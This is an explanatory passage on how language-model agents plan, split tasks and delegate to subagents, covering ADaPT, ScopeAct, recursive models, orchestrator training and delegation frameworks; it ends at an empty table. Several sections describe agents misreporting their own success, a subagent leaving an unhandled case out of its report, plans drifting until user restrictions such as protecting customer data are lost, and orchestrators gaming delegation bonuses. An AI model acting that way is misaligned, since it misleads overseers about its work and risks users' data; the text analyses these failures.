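The first planning methods for language models let the model choose the subtasks but gave it no chance to revise them. In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022) used one round of prompting to have the model break a problem into a list of easier ones, and a second to have it solve them in order, with each answer added to the prompt for the next.

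Zhou and colleagues tested this method on SCAN, where a model has to turn a command such as "look thrice after jump" into a sequence of actions (jump, look, look, look). On a set of commands that need long sequences, a GPT-3 model got 99.7% right with this method and 16.2% with chain-of-thought prompting, in which the examples in the prompt show reasoning written out before the answer. In seven of the method's 13 failures, the model treated "after" as "and". In the example they give, it translated both halves of the command correctly but joined them in the wrong order.

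Plan-and-solve prompting needs only one prompt. *Plan-and-Solve Prompting* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) replaced the popular phrase "Let's think step by step" with a request to devise a plan and then carry it out. Average accuracy on six sets of arithmetic problems rose from 70.4% to 72.9%, and to 76.7% when the prompt also told the model to pick out the relevant numbers and work out intermediate results. The model writes the plan and the solution in the same reply, so it can't observe anything in between. This matters little in arithmetic, where the question contains all the facts, but a model can't find out why the checkout page is slow by reasoning alone.

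ReAct, short for "reasoning and acting", lets the model plan between actions. An ordinary agent chooses each action from a set *A*. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, enlarged the set to *A* ∪ *L*, where *L* contains every possible piece of text. When the model chooses something from *L*, called a thought, nothing changes in the outside world and no observation comes back. The thought only joins the context for the next choice:

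*c*ₜ₊₁ = (*c*ₜ, thought).

In ReAct, a thought may break the goal into subgoals, note that one is finished, or change the plan after a surprise. Yao and colleagues tested this on ALFWorld, a text game set in a simulated household, with tasks such as examining a piece of paper under a desk lamp. The best ReAct prompt solved 71% of 134 games, compared with 45% for the best prompt without thoughts. When the thoughts covered only the state of the room and what remained to be done, the agent solved 53% and often misjudged when a subgoal was finished or which came next.

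*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes that these figures are good evidence for planning along the way. It attributes ReAct's success to the close similarity between the examples in the prompt and the task the model has to solve. In its experiments, small changes to the examples, such as using synonyms, could hurt performance. On this account, the model was largely copying a decomposition that a person had written into the prompt, so the ALFWorld results reveal little about whether it could revise one of its own.

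### Splitting only after a failure

A ReAct agent keeps its whole plan in one growing context and can change it at any step. Prasad, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *ADaPT*, proposed a stricter procedure that splits a task only when the agent has failed to do it in one piece. It uses an executor, which is a model in a ReAct loop with a limited number of actions, and a planner, which can be the same model with a different prompt. To carry out task *T* at depth *k*, starting from *k* = 1:

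1. If *k* is greater than the limit *d*, return "failed".
2. Give *T* to the executor, which works on it and reports whether it succeeded.
3. If it reports success, return "completed".
4. Otherwise, have the planner split *T* into a few subtasks, usually three to five, joined by AND or OR.
5. Run this whole procedure on each subtask at depth *k* + 1, and combine the results.

Subtasks joined by AND must all succeed. If they are joined by OR, the agent tries them in turn and stops once one succeeds. The depth limit guarantees that the procedure ends. With *d* = 3 and five subtasks in every plan, the executor runs at most 1 + 5 + 25 = 31 times.

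On the checkout page, the executor first gets the whole task. It compresses the scripts, times the page at 780 ms and reports failure. The planner then splits the task into three subtasks joined by AND: get the delivery dates within 100 ms, get everything else within 300 ms, and merge the changes and run the tests. The executor fails on the delivery dates because it can't speed up another firm's server. The planner splits that subtask into two options joined by OR, storing the dates for ten minutes or fetching them while the customer is still looking at the basket. Storing them breaks the test that requires fresh dates, so the executor fetches them early, which works. It then gets everything else within 300 ms on the first attempt, so the planner never splits that subtask.

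Nobody had to predict that the delivery dates would be the hard part. But ADaPT has no step for replacing a plan. If the planner leaves out a necessary subtask, splitting the existing subtasks further won't add it. ADaPT also has no step for undoing what a failed attempt left behind, such as the half-finished code for storing dates.

Prasad and colleagues compared ADaPT with four alternatives in three simulated environments, using GPT-3.5. Besides ALFWorld, they used WebShop, a shop where the agent must buy a product that fits a description, and TextCraft, a game they built in which the agent makes items from ingredients, some of which it may have to make first. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

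| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop | TextCraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, no separate plan | 43.3 | 32 | 19 |
| Fixed plan, then execution | 43.3 | 17 | 27 |
| Retry the whole task | 47.8 | 30 | 15 |
| Reflexion: retry with notes on the last failure | 57.5 | 35 | 32 |
| ADaPT | 71.6 | 44 | 52 |

The fixed plan did worse than no plan on WebShop, so planning alone doesn't explain ADaPT's lead. Extra computation doesn't seem to explain it either, because ADaPT made about as many model calls as the two retrying methods. ADaPT also split harder tasks further. In TextCraft, its successful runs averaged a depth of 1.9 on two-level recipes and 2.8 on three-level ones.

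These results are from 2023 and used a model that is now very weak, and Prasad and colleagues ran each test once to save money. TextCraft also suits the method, since every recipe comes with a correct decomposition. In another test, on ALFWorld, the team gave the executor examples of single skills but no complete tasks. The executor solved 3.3% of the games alone and 41.7% with ADaPT. The 3.3% fits the criticism of ReAct, because the loop of thoughts and actions achieved almost nothing without a worked example to copy. The rise to 41.7% is better evidence for decomposition at run time, although the planner's prompt contained examples of how to split household tasks.

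### When the agent misjudges its own success

ADaPT splits a task only when the executor, the same model that attempted the task, reports failure. Suppose the executor actually succeeds with probability *q* and, when it fails, reports success anyway with probability α. Then a share (1 − *q*)α of all tasks fail without being split. If *q* = 0.4 and α = 0.5, that is 30% of tasks, so even a perfect planner can't raise the success rate above 70%.

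Prasad and colleagues compared the agent's verdicts on its own work with the real results. On WebShop, the agent overestimated its success rate by more than 30 percentage points, but on ALFWorld and TextCraft it overestimated only slightly. An agent is either carrying a mug or not, but a sofa can match part of a customer's description, and a partial match is easy to mistake for a full one.

The opposite mistake is to report failure after a success. If this happens with probability β, then in a share *q*β of cases the agent splits a task it has already finished. At best, this wastes some model calls. Suppose, however, that the checkout page now meets the target, but chance delays push one reading to 405 ms. The agent starts three new subtasks on a page that already works, and any of them may break it. A larger sample of visits would reduce both kinds of error. Changing the threshold for reporting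 success reduces one only by increasing the other, so the better threshold depends on whether a missed failure or a needless split does more damage.

### Models that call themselves

Some newer systems let the model write its decomposition as a program. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a system for handling inputs too long for a context window. The system stores the input as a variable in a programming environment and gives the model only a few facts about it, such as its length and opening words. The model writes code to look at parts of the input, split it, and call a language model on the pieces. The environment runs the code and returns a short extract of the output, and the model then writes more code. The run ends when the model stores a final answer.

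Suppose the shop has 40,000 customer complaints and the owner wants to know how many concern a slow checkout. A search for the word "slow" would miss complaints like "I gave up waiting". The model can write a loop that sends 100 complaints at a time to a fresh model call, 400 calls in all, and adds up the counts. This saves it from writing out 400 requests and keeps the complaints from filling its context window. If the first few counts look wrong, it can rewrite the loop.

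The recursive system, with GPT-5 writing the code and the smaller GPT-5-mini handling the pieces, helped more when the answer depended on more of the input. On questions about 1,000 documents, where the answer lay in a few of them, it scored 92%. OpenCode, an ordinary coding agent, scored 94% with the documents in a file, so keeping the text outside the context window was enough for this task. On OOLONG-Pairs, where the answer depends on nearly every pair of entries in a list, OpenCode scored 4.8 out of 100. The recursive system scored 43.9 without calling other models, 58.0 with one level of calls and 76.0 with three levels.

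More levels didn't always help. Qwen3-Coder, another model, scored 66% on questions about computer code with no calls and 44% with three levels. Its programs often contained syntax errors, and Zhang and colleagues found that the lower-level calls had the same problem.

They also found that runs often recovered from a bad first decomposition, but that a good one still made a clear difference to the final score. A test on long reasoning problems supports this. GPT-5.2 solved 38.7% of them alone and 50.6% as a recursive system, but its mathematics score fell from 26.0% to 5.6%. When the prompt included hints on how to decompose the problems, the mathematics score rose to 32.0% and the overall score to 65.6%. The model had the tools to revise its plan with or without the hints, so the freedom to revise didn't make up for poor subtasks.

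Each call solves its piece in its own context. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes the arrangement as a stack of frames, in which the running model reads only the top frame and passes only its answer down to the frame below. This keeps each context short, but a parent call that gets a wrong answer doesn't receive the reasoning behind it, which makes it harder to tell whether to repeat the subtask or divide it differently.

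### A planner that returns when work stalls

Calling a large model before every action is slow and expensive. *ScopeAct* (Linghua Zhang, 2026) gives most of the work on a smartphone to a small, cheap model and calls the large one only to plan, rescue and review. The large model first writes an ordered list of subgoals, each with a completion condition, such as "stop when the saved expense is displayed", and any text to enter. For each subgoal, the small model picks one action at a time, such as tapping a particular button, from a list that ordinary software has prepared.

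When the small model marks a subgoal as complete, the software checks for signs of progress and starts the next one without calling the planner. The software returns control to the planner early if the small model outputs a request for help, if the same screen keeps reappearing, or if one subgoal has taken 12 actions. The planner can then rewrite the current subgoal, replace the ones after it, or end the task. Once the list is finished, the planner compares the state of the phone with the user's original instruction and adds subgoals if something is missing. Unlike ADaPT, ScopeAct can therefore repair a plan that left something out.

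On AndroidWorld, a set of 116 kinds of task in 20 apps, ScopeAct completed 96.3% of tasks under a generous limit on actions and 81.0% under the official limit. The best competing systems reached 92.8% and 79.3%. ScopeAct called the large model 5.3 times per task, compared with 18.7 to 85 times for the six strongest competitors. These results come from a single benchmark, and the 96.3% figure relies on a scoring program that Zhang corrected to accept some valid results the official one rejects, which changed only six of ScopeAct's 348 results.

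Zhang also removed parts of the system one at a time. Under the generous limit, success fell from 96.3% to 60.3% without rescue and to 74.4% without the final review. The 74.4% figure partly reflects how often the system can finish every subtask in its plan and still miss the goal. On tasks that didn't ask for an answer, the version without review reached the end of its list 254 times and had done what the user wanted in 196 of them. The full system succeeded on 251 of the same 254. That gain comes partly from the check itself and partly from the extra work that a review can start.

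### Retries, menus and plans that stay on paper

The systems differ in which decisions they leave to run time and which they settle in advance:

| System | Whether to split | Subtasks and order | When to abandon the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed workflow | Programmer decides | Programmer decides | Never |
| Least-to-most | Always | Model decides at the start | Never |
| ReAct | Model decides at any step | Model decides at any step | Model decides at any step |
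| ADaPT | After a reported failure | Planner decides after the failure | Never, but it can split a subtask further |
| Recursive language model | Model decides in code | Model decides in code | Model decides after seeing the output |
| ScopeAct | Always | Planner decides at the start and can revise | After an interruption or at the end of the list |

An agent that only retries makes none of these decisions. In the retry method that Prasad and colleagues tested, each attempt could differ from the last because the model's choices are partly random, but the method didn't split the task. Reflexion's notes on past failures may change how the agent approaches the next attempt, which is a form of learning from results, but they don't split the task either.

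A router is a program or model that sends each request down one of several prepared paths. A shop's router might send a complaint to "payments", "delivery" or "website", but a person has already decided what each path contains. The small model in ScopeAct makes a similar choice at every step, from a menu that changes with the screen. When Zhang gave the model whole tasks without the planner, it completed 16.7% of them. It could respond to what was on the screen, so it was acting on results, but it could not create a subgoal. A router that tries "website" after "payments" fails makes one of the four decisions, since it abandons a path because of a result.

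An agent can also rewrite its plan without changing what it does. It might write "the scripts aren't the problem, so I should look at the delivery server" and then compress the scripts again. In ReAct, a revised plan is more text in the context, and the next action doesn't have to follow it. One test is to delete the revised plan from the context and let the model choose again. If the probabilities of its possible next actions stay the same, the revision had no effect. In ADaPT and ScopeAct, a revision is harder to ignore because the software replaces the executor's old subtask with the new one.

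### What replanning costs

Changing the plan can mean redoing finished work. Reflexion repeats the whole task even if only one part of it failed. ADaPT keeps finished subtasks, but it can waste effort because it always tries a task whole before splitting it. Suppose an attempt at the whole task takes effort *e* and succeeds with probability *q*, while splitting the task from the start takes effort *D*. Trying the whole task first takes *e* + (1 − *q*)*D* on average, which is less than *D* only if *e* < *qD*. In TextCraft, the ReAct agent solved 1.8% of the recipes with three levels, so trying one of those whole would save effort only if the attempt took less than about 1.8% of the effort of splitting it from the start. An agent that can recognise a task it would fail at whole should split it at once, as ScopeAct does with every task.

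An agent can also oscillate, repeatedly returning to a plan it has already given up. For example, an agent trying to keep a page fast and its delivery dates fresh may switch back and forth between storing the dates and fetching them on every visit, even though each change is a reasonable response to the latest result. Yao and colleagues found a simpler version in ReAct, which often got stuck repeating the same thoughts and actions. Recording which plans were tried and why each one failed can help the agent notice the repetition. ScopeAct relies partly on software that watches for repeated screens and lack of progress. This software triggered 118 of the 414 rescues, and the small model requested the other 296. Removing the software lowered the success rate only to 95.1%, but raised the number of actions per task from 14.3 to 16.0.

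The plan can also drift away from the original goal. "Make the checkout page load in under 400 ms" becomes "get delivery dates within 100 ms", then "find a faster source of delivery dates", then "compare delivery firms". Each step follows from the one before, but the agent ends up working on something the owner never asked for. If each revision starts from the previous version and has a 95% chance of preserving everything essential, the chance that the goal is intact after ten revisions is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Going back to the owner's words for every revision prevents the losses from building up.

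Restrictions are especially easy to lose this way. In ADaPT's algorithm, the planner's input is the subtask it has to split, so a planner splitting "get delivery dates within 100 ms" may never receive the instruction not to touch customer data. It could propose sending every customer's address to the delivery firm overnight, which might well meet the 100 ms target. ScopeAct's final review compares the result with the original instruction, but by then the delivery firm would already have the addresses. The restriction has to be part of every subtask it could affect, including those the agent delegates.

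## Delegating subtasks to other agents

The two speed-ups on the checkout page don't depend on each other, so the shop's agent could start a second agent, give it the target of 100 ms for delivery dates, and work on the rest of the page in the meantime. The first agent would then be an orchestrator, which divides the task, assigns the parts and combines the results. The second would be a subagent, which an orchestrator starts for one subtask. After an agent decomposes a task into subtasks, it can delegate one by giving another agent both the subtask and the authority to choose how to do it.

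### What delegation adds to decomposition

Castelfranchi and Falcone argued in *Towards a theory of delegation for agent-based systems* (1998) that research on agents needed a theory of delegation, partly because people often think of an agent as something that performs tasks on another's behalf. They described two complementary attitudes, in which one agent delegates a goal and the other adopts it. In the checkout page example, the orchestrator decides that delivery dates must load faster and delegates that goal to a subagent. The subagent adopts the goal and decides whether to store the dates, fetch them earlier or try something else.

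An agent's autonomy can be defined by the kind and level of delegation. For example, the same model has a lot of freedom if its task is "get the dates within 100 ms", and almost none if the orchestrator tells it which line of code to change.

The subagent also needs authority, because without permission to edit files it could only give advice. Someone must also be accountable for what it does. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, treats this as the main difference between delegation and decomposition. A subagent that ends after its report can't compensate anyone for damage, so in practice the orchestrator is accountable for it, and a person or company is accountable for the orchestrator. In the paper's framework, an agent can't escape accountability by blaming a subcontractor.

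An orchestrator may delegate a subtask because it can't do the work itself, or to save its time and context window for other work. The reason affects how well it can check the result. An orchestrator that could have done the subtask itself can probably judge another agent's attempt, but one that lacks the skill may have to rely on the other agent's report.

### From function calls to independent peers

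Getting another piece of software to do something doesn't always involve delegation. It depends on how much the other side decides:

| What the agent calls | Who chooses the steps | Can it decline? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function | A programmer, in advance | No | Add up the prices in a basket |
| Tool | Mostly a programmer, in advance | Only by returning an error | Run the timing script |
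| Subagent | The subagent, within its brief | It can object or report failure | Get delivery dates within 100 ms |
| Independent peer | The peer, which also serves somebody else | Yes, and it can bargain | Ask the delivery firm's agent for faster access |

The same kind of tool call can leave a subagent with choices to make or with almost none. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the technical report on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes an orchestrator that delegates through two ordinary tools, one that creates a subagent with a name and a system prompt and another that sends it a task. In one run, the orchestrator had to build a web page from 24 hours of video game recordings. It started 32 subagents, one per recording, to work out what happened and when the player reached a new level. These subagents had to choose which frames to look at. Later it started nine more to cut short clips,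 and the instructions for one of them gave the start time, the end time and the exact command to run, which left that subagent with hardly more discretion than a function.

Tomašev and colleagues call the first kind of assignment open-ended delegation and the second atomic execution. An open-ended assignment can include authority to delegate further, in which case the subagent orchestrates its own subtask.

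An independent peer acts for someone else, so its goals may conflict with those of the agent delegating to it. The delivery firm's agent may aim to reduce requests to the firm's server, while the shop's agent aims to send more. Economists call this the principal-agent problem, where "agent" means anyone who acts for someone else and may have different interests.

### Announcing a task and taking bids

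One of the first protocols for dividing work among peers was the Contract Net, which Reid Smith published in 1980. It has four steps:

1. An agent with a task to give away, the manager, announces it to the others.
2. Agents that could do the task send bids describing what they can offer.
3. The manager awards the task to the most suitable bidder.
4. The winner, called the contractor, does the work and reports the result.

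A contractor can announce part of its task in the same way and become the manager for that part, so no agent has to be in charge of the whole network.

Most orchestrators today don't take bids for subtasks because they create the workers themselves. *SwarmBench* (2026), which tests how well language models orchestrate, defines a subagent by four things the orchestrator specifies: a role, a model, tools and a local context that contains the subtask. The subagent doesn't exist until the orchestrator has chosen all four, so it can't bid for the subtask.

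Bidding becomes useful again when the agents belong to different companies. Tomašev and colleagues propose markets where agents bid with an estimated cost, a duration, a privacy guarantee and a deposit they lose if they fail. But a bid is only as reliable as the agent's estimate of its own ability, which can be badly wrong, as it was for ADaPT's agents at online shopping. An auction among such agents could favour the most overconfident one. The deposit discourages overconfident bids only if the manager can tell that the work failed.

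### One delegation from start to finish

After timing the checkout page, the orchestrator writes this brief for a subagent:

- **Goal:** Delivery dates reach the checkout page within 100 ms on at least 97.5% of visits.
- **Known so far:** On slow visits, the page waits 550 ms for the delivery firm's server.
- **Limits:** Do not touch prices or customer data. Existing tests must still pass.
- **Tools:** The timing script, the tests, and an editor that can change a copy of the delivery code.
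- **Output:** A list of changed files, timings before and after, failed attempts, and remaining doubts.
- **Budget:** 50 tool calls. Then stop and report.

Moonshot used budgets of about this size, with limits of 50 or 100 steps for each subagent depending on the test.

The subagent starts with its own context window, which contains the brief but not the owner's original message or anything the orchestrator has read. Having separate windows keeps the subagent's searches and failed attempts out of the orchestrator's context. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) describes the same arrangement in Claude Code, where subagents search large codebases in the background and return only their main findings.

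The disadvantage is that the subagent doesn't know anything the brief leaves out. An orchestrator that has spent an hour with the code can easily write a brief that makes sense only to an agent that has also read the code. Tomašev and colleagues compare this to the "authority gradient" in aviation, where a large gap in experience or rank makes communication worse because the senior person assumes too much and the junior person doesn't object. They suggest that a subagent's tendency to please can likewise make it reluctant to question a bad request.

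The harness also sets the subagent's permissions. The sentence "do not touch customer data" works only if the model follows it, whereas a subagent without access to the customer database can't change it at all. Tomašev and colleagues recommend that an orchestrator pass on only the permissions that the subtask requires. If *P*₀ is the orchestrator's set of permissions, *P*₁ the subagent's, and *P*₂ that of any agent the subagent starts, then

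*P*₂ ⊆ *P*₁ ⊆ *P*₀.

Some actions may be necessary but too risky to allow in advance. *SemaClaw* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for personal agents in which the harness stops before a high-risk operation and prompts the user for approval.

As in the ADaPT example, the subagent's eventual fix is to fetch the dates while the customer is still looking at the basket. The dates now arrive in time on 196 of 200 visits. The subagent returns one message with the timings and the two files it changed, and reports that all tests pass.

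All of this is true, but customers who press "buy now" skip the basket, so they still have to wait. The subagent saw that button in the code but left it out of its message. The orchestrator runs the timing script again and also gets 98%, because the script always goes through the basket. Repeating a subagent's test can show that it reported the result correctly, but it doesn't reveal what the test leaves out. To find the problem, the orchestrator has to time some visits that start with "buy now".

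Having another agent do the check doesn't solve this by itself. Anthropic warns that a verifier whose only criterion is whether the output is "good" will approve whatever it receives. Checking the result may also miss how the subagent got it. Tomašev and colleagues therefore distinguish monitoring the outcome from monitoring the process, and recommend monitoring the process when a task is long or critical, or when the method matters as much as the result.

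Once the subagent has fixed the "buy now" route, the orchestrator merges the subagent's changes with the other speed-up, runs the tests and times the whole page, which is the only timing that measures what the owner asked for.

### What each handover leaves out

The "buy now" problem got lost because a short message replaced a long record. This can happen at every handover:

| Handover | What the receiver gets | What may be missing |
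|---|---|---|
| Owner to orchestrator | A request | Why she wants a faster page |
| Orchestrator to subagent | A brief | Her exact words, and ideas already ruled out |
| Subagent to orchestrator | A summary | Failed attempts, doubts and unusual cases |
| Orchestrator to owner | A final report | Which parts nobody checked |

Information passes from one subagent to another through the orchestrator, so it is handed over twice. In Anthropic's example of a code review, one subagent looks for security flaws and another assesses the overall design. If the first finds a flaw in how users log in, the orchestrator has to recognise that this matters to the second and pass it on. Anthropic reports that important details are often lost after several such handovers, and the user's restrictions can be among them.

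Subagents can preserve details that don't fit in a short message by writing their findings to a file. In Moonshot's video game example, the orchestrator told a subagent to save its analysis in a file, and later read 32 files before building the web page. But reading all the files uses up context window space that delegation was supposed to save, and each file contains only what the subagent selected.

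### Teams and shared state

In an agent team, as Anthropic describes it, a coordinator starts several workers that stay active after their first task. They take tasks from a shared queue and gradually learn their part of the work. This would suit a company moving 40 separate services to new software, because a worker could spend days on the same service. But workers can't easily share what they find as they work, and two of them may make incompatible changes to the same file.

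Agents with shared state work without a coordinator, reading from and writing to a common store such as a database or a document. If the agent working on delivery dates discovers that the page requests them twice, the agent working on the rest of the page can read this immediately. Two agents may follow the same lead, or keep responding to each other's notes without making progress. Somebody has to decide in advance when the work ends, for example after a fixed time or several rounds with no new findings.

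Anthropic also describes a message bus, where agents subscribe to the kinds of event they handle and a router sends each event to the agents subscribed to it. This suits work such as handling security alerts, where nobody knows in advance what will arrive. But if the router drops an alert, the loss may go unnoticed.

Anthropic recommends that most users start with an orchestrator and subagents, since this handles the widest range of problems with the least coordination. Its article gives practical examples but no measurements, so the recommendation is advice from a company that builds such systems rather than an experimental result.

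Systems can also mix these patterns. In *ArcticSwarm* (2026), a system for long research questions, an orchestrator creates tasks, but agents also share a message board. A subagent that finishes a task keeps its record of the work and returns to a pool, where it can review other agents' results. The harness changes its instructions and tools with each assignment, so the same agent can browse the web for one task and act as a reviewer for the next. The orchestrator can't send the user a report until late in the run, when the harness adds the tool for doing so.

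### Splitting until each result can be checked

The central rule in Tomašev and colleagues' framework is "contract-first decomposition". An agent may delegate a task only if there is a precise way to verify the result. For a task *T*, the rule works like this:

1. Look for a check of *T* that is precise and affordable, such as a test or a formal proof.
2. If there is one, write it into the assignment and delegate *T*.
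3. If not, split *T* and apply the rule to each part.

The goal "make the checkout trustworthy" has no software test. An orchestrator could split it into showing the full price before payment, displaying the returns policy, and making the page look professional. Software can test the first two, but it may never be able to test the third, however finely the orchestrator splits it. The framework allows for human judges and a way to settle disputes, so the orchestrator can stop splitting there and have a person judge the result, at a higher cost.

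The rule does not guarantee that the parts cover the whole task. A page can show the full price and the returns policy and still put customers off. An orchestrator therefore needs a final review of the whole task, like the one in ScopeAct. Splitting a task further also creates more handovers. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge the overhead of negotiating and checking, and suggest that short, predictable, low-stakes tasks skip the procedure.

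The rest of the framework covers choosing whom to delegate to, replacing an agent that performs badly, and responsibility in long chains. If agent A delegates to B and B delegates part of the work to C, B must check C's work and answer to A for it. A checks B's own work and also checks that B verified C's. At some points in a long chain, the framework may require a "liability firebreak", where the agent must either accept full liability for everything further down or stop and ask the human for renewed authority. Since software has no money, a company or insurer would presumably have to pay for any liability the agent accepts.

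The paper contains no experiments, so the framework as a whole is untested. Some of its parts are old and widely used, including automated tests, limited permissions and the Contract Net. Others are still proposals, including agents' bids backed by deposits, panels that settle disputes, and liability that passes along a chain of language-model agents. Existing protocols don't support every part of the framework. For example, A2A, Google's protocol for communication between agents, lets an agent mark a task as completed but has no standard way to attach proof. Tomašev and colleagues suggest adding a field that states the required evidence in advance, so that an agent that couldn't supply it would have to decline the job.

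### When delegation is legitimate

A delegation can succeed technically and still be one that the user never properly agreed to. Mateescu, in *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), proposes five conditions that delegation to an AI system should meet. Applied to the shop, they look like this:

| Condition | What the owner needs | How it could fail |
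|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | To choose what she delegates and to withdraw it | A default setting lets the agent hire outside agents |
| Bounded scope | Clear limits on what the agent may do | Work on the page grows into a change of delivery firm |
| Intelligible oversight | To be able to find out what the agent did and why | The log lists 400 tool calls and gives no reasons |
| Contestability | To be able to interrupt, revise or reverse it | The agent has already signed a contract |
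| Preserved human capacities | People who can still understand and judge the work | After a year, nobody at the shop understands the checkout |

The first four conditions mostly concern settings, limits, logs and ways to undo an action, so an auditor could examine them on the day the agent starts. The fifth can fail slowly even if nothing goes wrong. To support this, Mateescu cites a survey of 666 people that found an association between frequent use of AI tools and weaker critical thinking. The survey didn't study delegation to agents, as he acknowledges, and it doesn't show that using the tools weakened people's critical thinking.

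It isn't obvious whose capacities matter, either. An owner who could never read code doesn't lose that ability by delegating, but the engineer who used to maintain the page might. Tomašev and colleagues suggest occasionally giving people tasks that an agent could do, so that they keep their skills. This deliberately makes the work less efficient, and neither paper tests how much practice would be enough.

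### Training an orchestrator

Current systems rely mainly on prompts to make a model delegate well. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) described how Anthropic's research system used a long prompt that fixed the roles of some subagents and how many subagents to start. Epoch AI expected developers to replace such prompts by training models to make these decisions.

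Some models with the tools to delegate hardly use them. Zhu and colleagues describe "pseudo-orchestration", in which a supposed orchestrator does most of the reasoning itself. In their system, the model first writes a graph of tasks, which ordinary software then runs. Moonshot instead used reinforcement learning to teach K2.5 when to delegate. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) calls this the most openly documented industrial case of trained orchestration that it covers, though outsiders can't fully reproduce the training.

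Moonshot trained only the orchestrator. The subagents ran on fixed earlier versions of the model, and Moonshot treated their answers as observations, like the output of any other tool. If both had changed at once, it would have been hard to tell whether the orchestrator or the subagents had caused a good or bad answer. Moonshot began with small subagents to save computation and later switched to larger ones.

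*Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025), another survey, describes work that reverses K2.5's approach of training an orchestrator to work with existing subagents. Researchers keep the main model fixed and train a subagent to search for documents. In one version, the subagent gets a reward of 1 if the main model answers correctly using those documents, and 0 otherwise, so it learns to find documents the main model can use.

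For a task *x* and a solution *y*, Moonshot's reward is

*r*(*x*, *y*) = λ₁ · *r*ₚₐᵣₐₗₗₑₗ + λ₂ · *r*_finish + *r*_perf(*x*, *y*).

The last term scores the solution. The first rewards the orchestrator for starting subagents, to prevent what Moonshot calls serial collapse. In a made-up example, an orchestrator early in training solves 50% of tasks alone but only 40% with subagents, because its briefs are still poor. If it were rewarded only for success, it would learn to stop delegating before it got any better at it. A bonus of 0.2 for starting subagents raises the average reward for delegating from 0.4 to 0.6, above the 0.5 for working alone, so the orchestrator keeps practising.

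If this were the only bonus, the orchestrator could earn it by starting dozens of subagents and giving them nothing useful to do. The middle term therefore rewards it for subtasks that the subagents complete. The orchestrator could still earn both bonuses by assigning trivial subtasks, but Moonshot gradually reduces λ₁ and λ₂ to zero, so by the end of training the reward depends only on the quality of the solution.

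A limit on time gives the orchestrator a continuing reason to delegate. Moonshot divides a run into stages and counts "critical steps":

critical steps = Σ (*S*_main + maxᵢ *S*_sub,ᵢ), summed over all stages.

Here *S*_main is the number of steps the orchestrator takes in a stage, and *S*_sub,ᵢ is the number subagent *i* takes. Only the slowest subagent in each stage adds to the total. If the orchestrator uses one step to start two subagents, which take 40 and 25 steps, the total is 41. Splitting the 25-step job wouldn't change this, but splitting the 40-step job into two equal parts would reduce the total to 26. Moonshot also trained the model on tasks too large to finish within the limit one step at a time, without telling it to work in parallel.

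According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5*, the announcement of the model, the orchestrator can direct up to 100 subagents and 1,500 tool calls. The survey of orchestration reports that Moonshot claims up to 300 subagents and 4,000 steps for the next version, K2.6. The technical report gives these scores, all from Moonshot's own tests:

| Test | K2.5 alone | K2.5 with subagents |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp: answers that are hard to find online | 60.6 | 78.4 |
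| WideSearch: large collections of facts | 72.7 | 79.0 |
| Moonshot's in-house test | 41.6 | 58.3 |

Moonshot also reports that subagents made reaching a given score on WideSearch 3 to 4.5 times faster. Moonshot built its in-house test from tasks that reward working in parallel, so the test favours delegation. It also compared a trained orchestrator with a single agent, so the scores don't separate the effect of the training from the effect of having subagents.

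Context limits partly explain the large gain on BrowseComp. K2.5 alone failed automatically whenever a task outgrew its context window. When the harness instead cleared the history each time it became too long, the single agent scored 74.9, which cuts the subagents' lead from 17.8 points to 3.5. The count of critical steps leaves out every subagent except the slowest, so a run that looks short by this measure may have used many times more tokens than a single agent would.

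## When splitting and delegating work improves results

Delegation usually takes more tokens than working alone, so it has to give something in return. The case for it has four premises:

1. Parts of the task can run in parallel, so several agents finish sooner than one.
2. Separate context windows keep each agent focused on its own part.
3. Independent attempts catch errors that a single attempt would miss.
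4. Coordinating the agents costs less than these gains are worth.

Delegating could be worthwhile for speed, focus or fewer errors alone, but only if the benefit outweighs the added work of coordination. Whether it does depends on the task and the agents.

### The limit that sequential work sets on speed

Suppose that a share *f* of the work can run in parallel on *n* agents, while the rest has to happen in order. If one agent needs one unit of time for everything, *n* agents need (1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*, so the speed-up is

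*S* = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*).

This is Amdahl's law, named after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, who made the argument about multiprocessor computers in 1967. If 80% of the work can be done in parallel, 10 agents finish 1 / (0.2 + 0.08), or about 3.6, times as fast as one. A hundred agents finish 4.8 times as fast, and no number of agents can finish more than five times as fast, because the sequential 20% still takes as long as before. On the checkout page, everything except the two speed-ups is sequential.

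The formula also leaves out coordination time. Suppose each agent adds 1% of the original time for writing its brief, reading its report and merging its changes. The fastest team then has about nine agents and is 2.6 times as fast as one agent. A team of 40 is only 1.6 times as fast, and a team of 80 is slightly slower than one agent.

*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that, on application development tasks, the tokens used per agent fell until the team had about eight agents and then rose. The total kept rising as the team grew, so a team of eight still used more tokens than a smaller one.

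### 354 tasks with and without subagents

*When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (Li, Li et al., 2026) tested delegation in three coding agents. Codex ran on the model GPT-5.4, Claude Code on Opus 5 and Kimi Code on K3. Each agent attempted 354 tasks twice, once with subagents available and once without. When subagents were available, the orchestrator decided whether and when to start them. The model, prompt, software environment and time limit were the same in both runs.

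A hundred of the tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, where the agent fixes one reported problem in an existing program, usually by changing a few dozen lines at most. The other 254 were long tasks from four benchmarks. In RepoZero, the agent rewrites software in another programming language. In NL2Repo, it builds a project from a written specification. In ProgramBench, it recreates a program from its documentation and a working copy whose code it can't read. In LoopsBench, it works through a long series of development tasks that depend on one another. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent solved completely, with and without subagents.

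| Benchmark | Tasks | Codex | Claude Code | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
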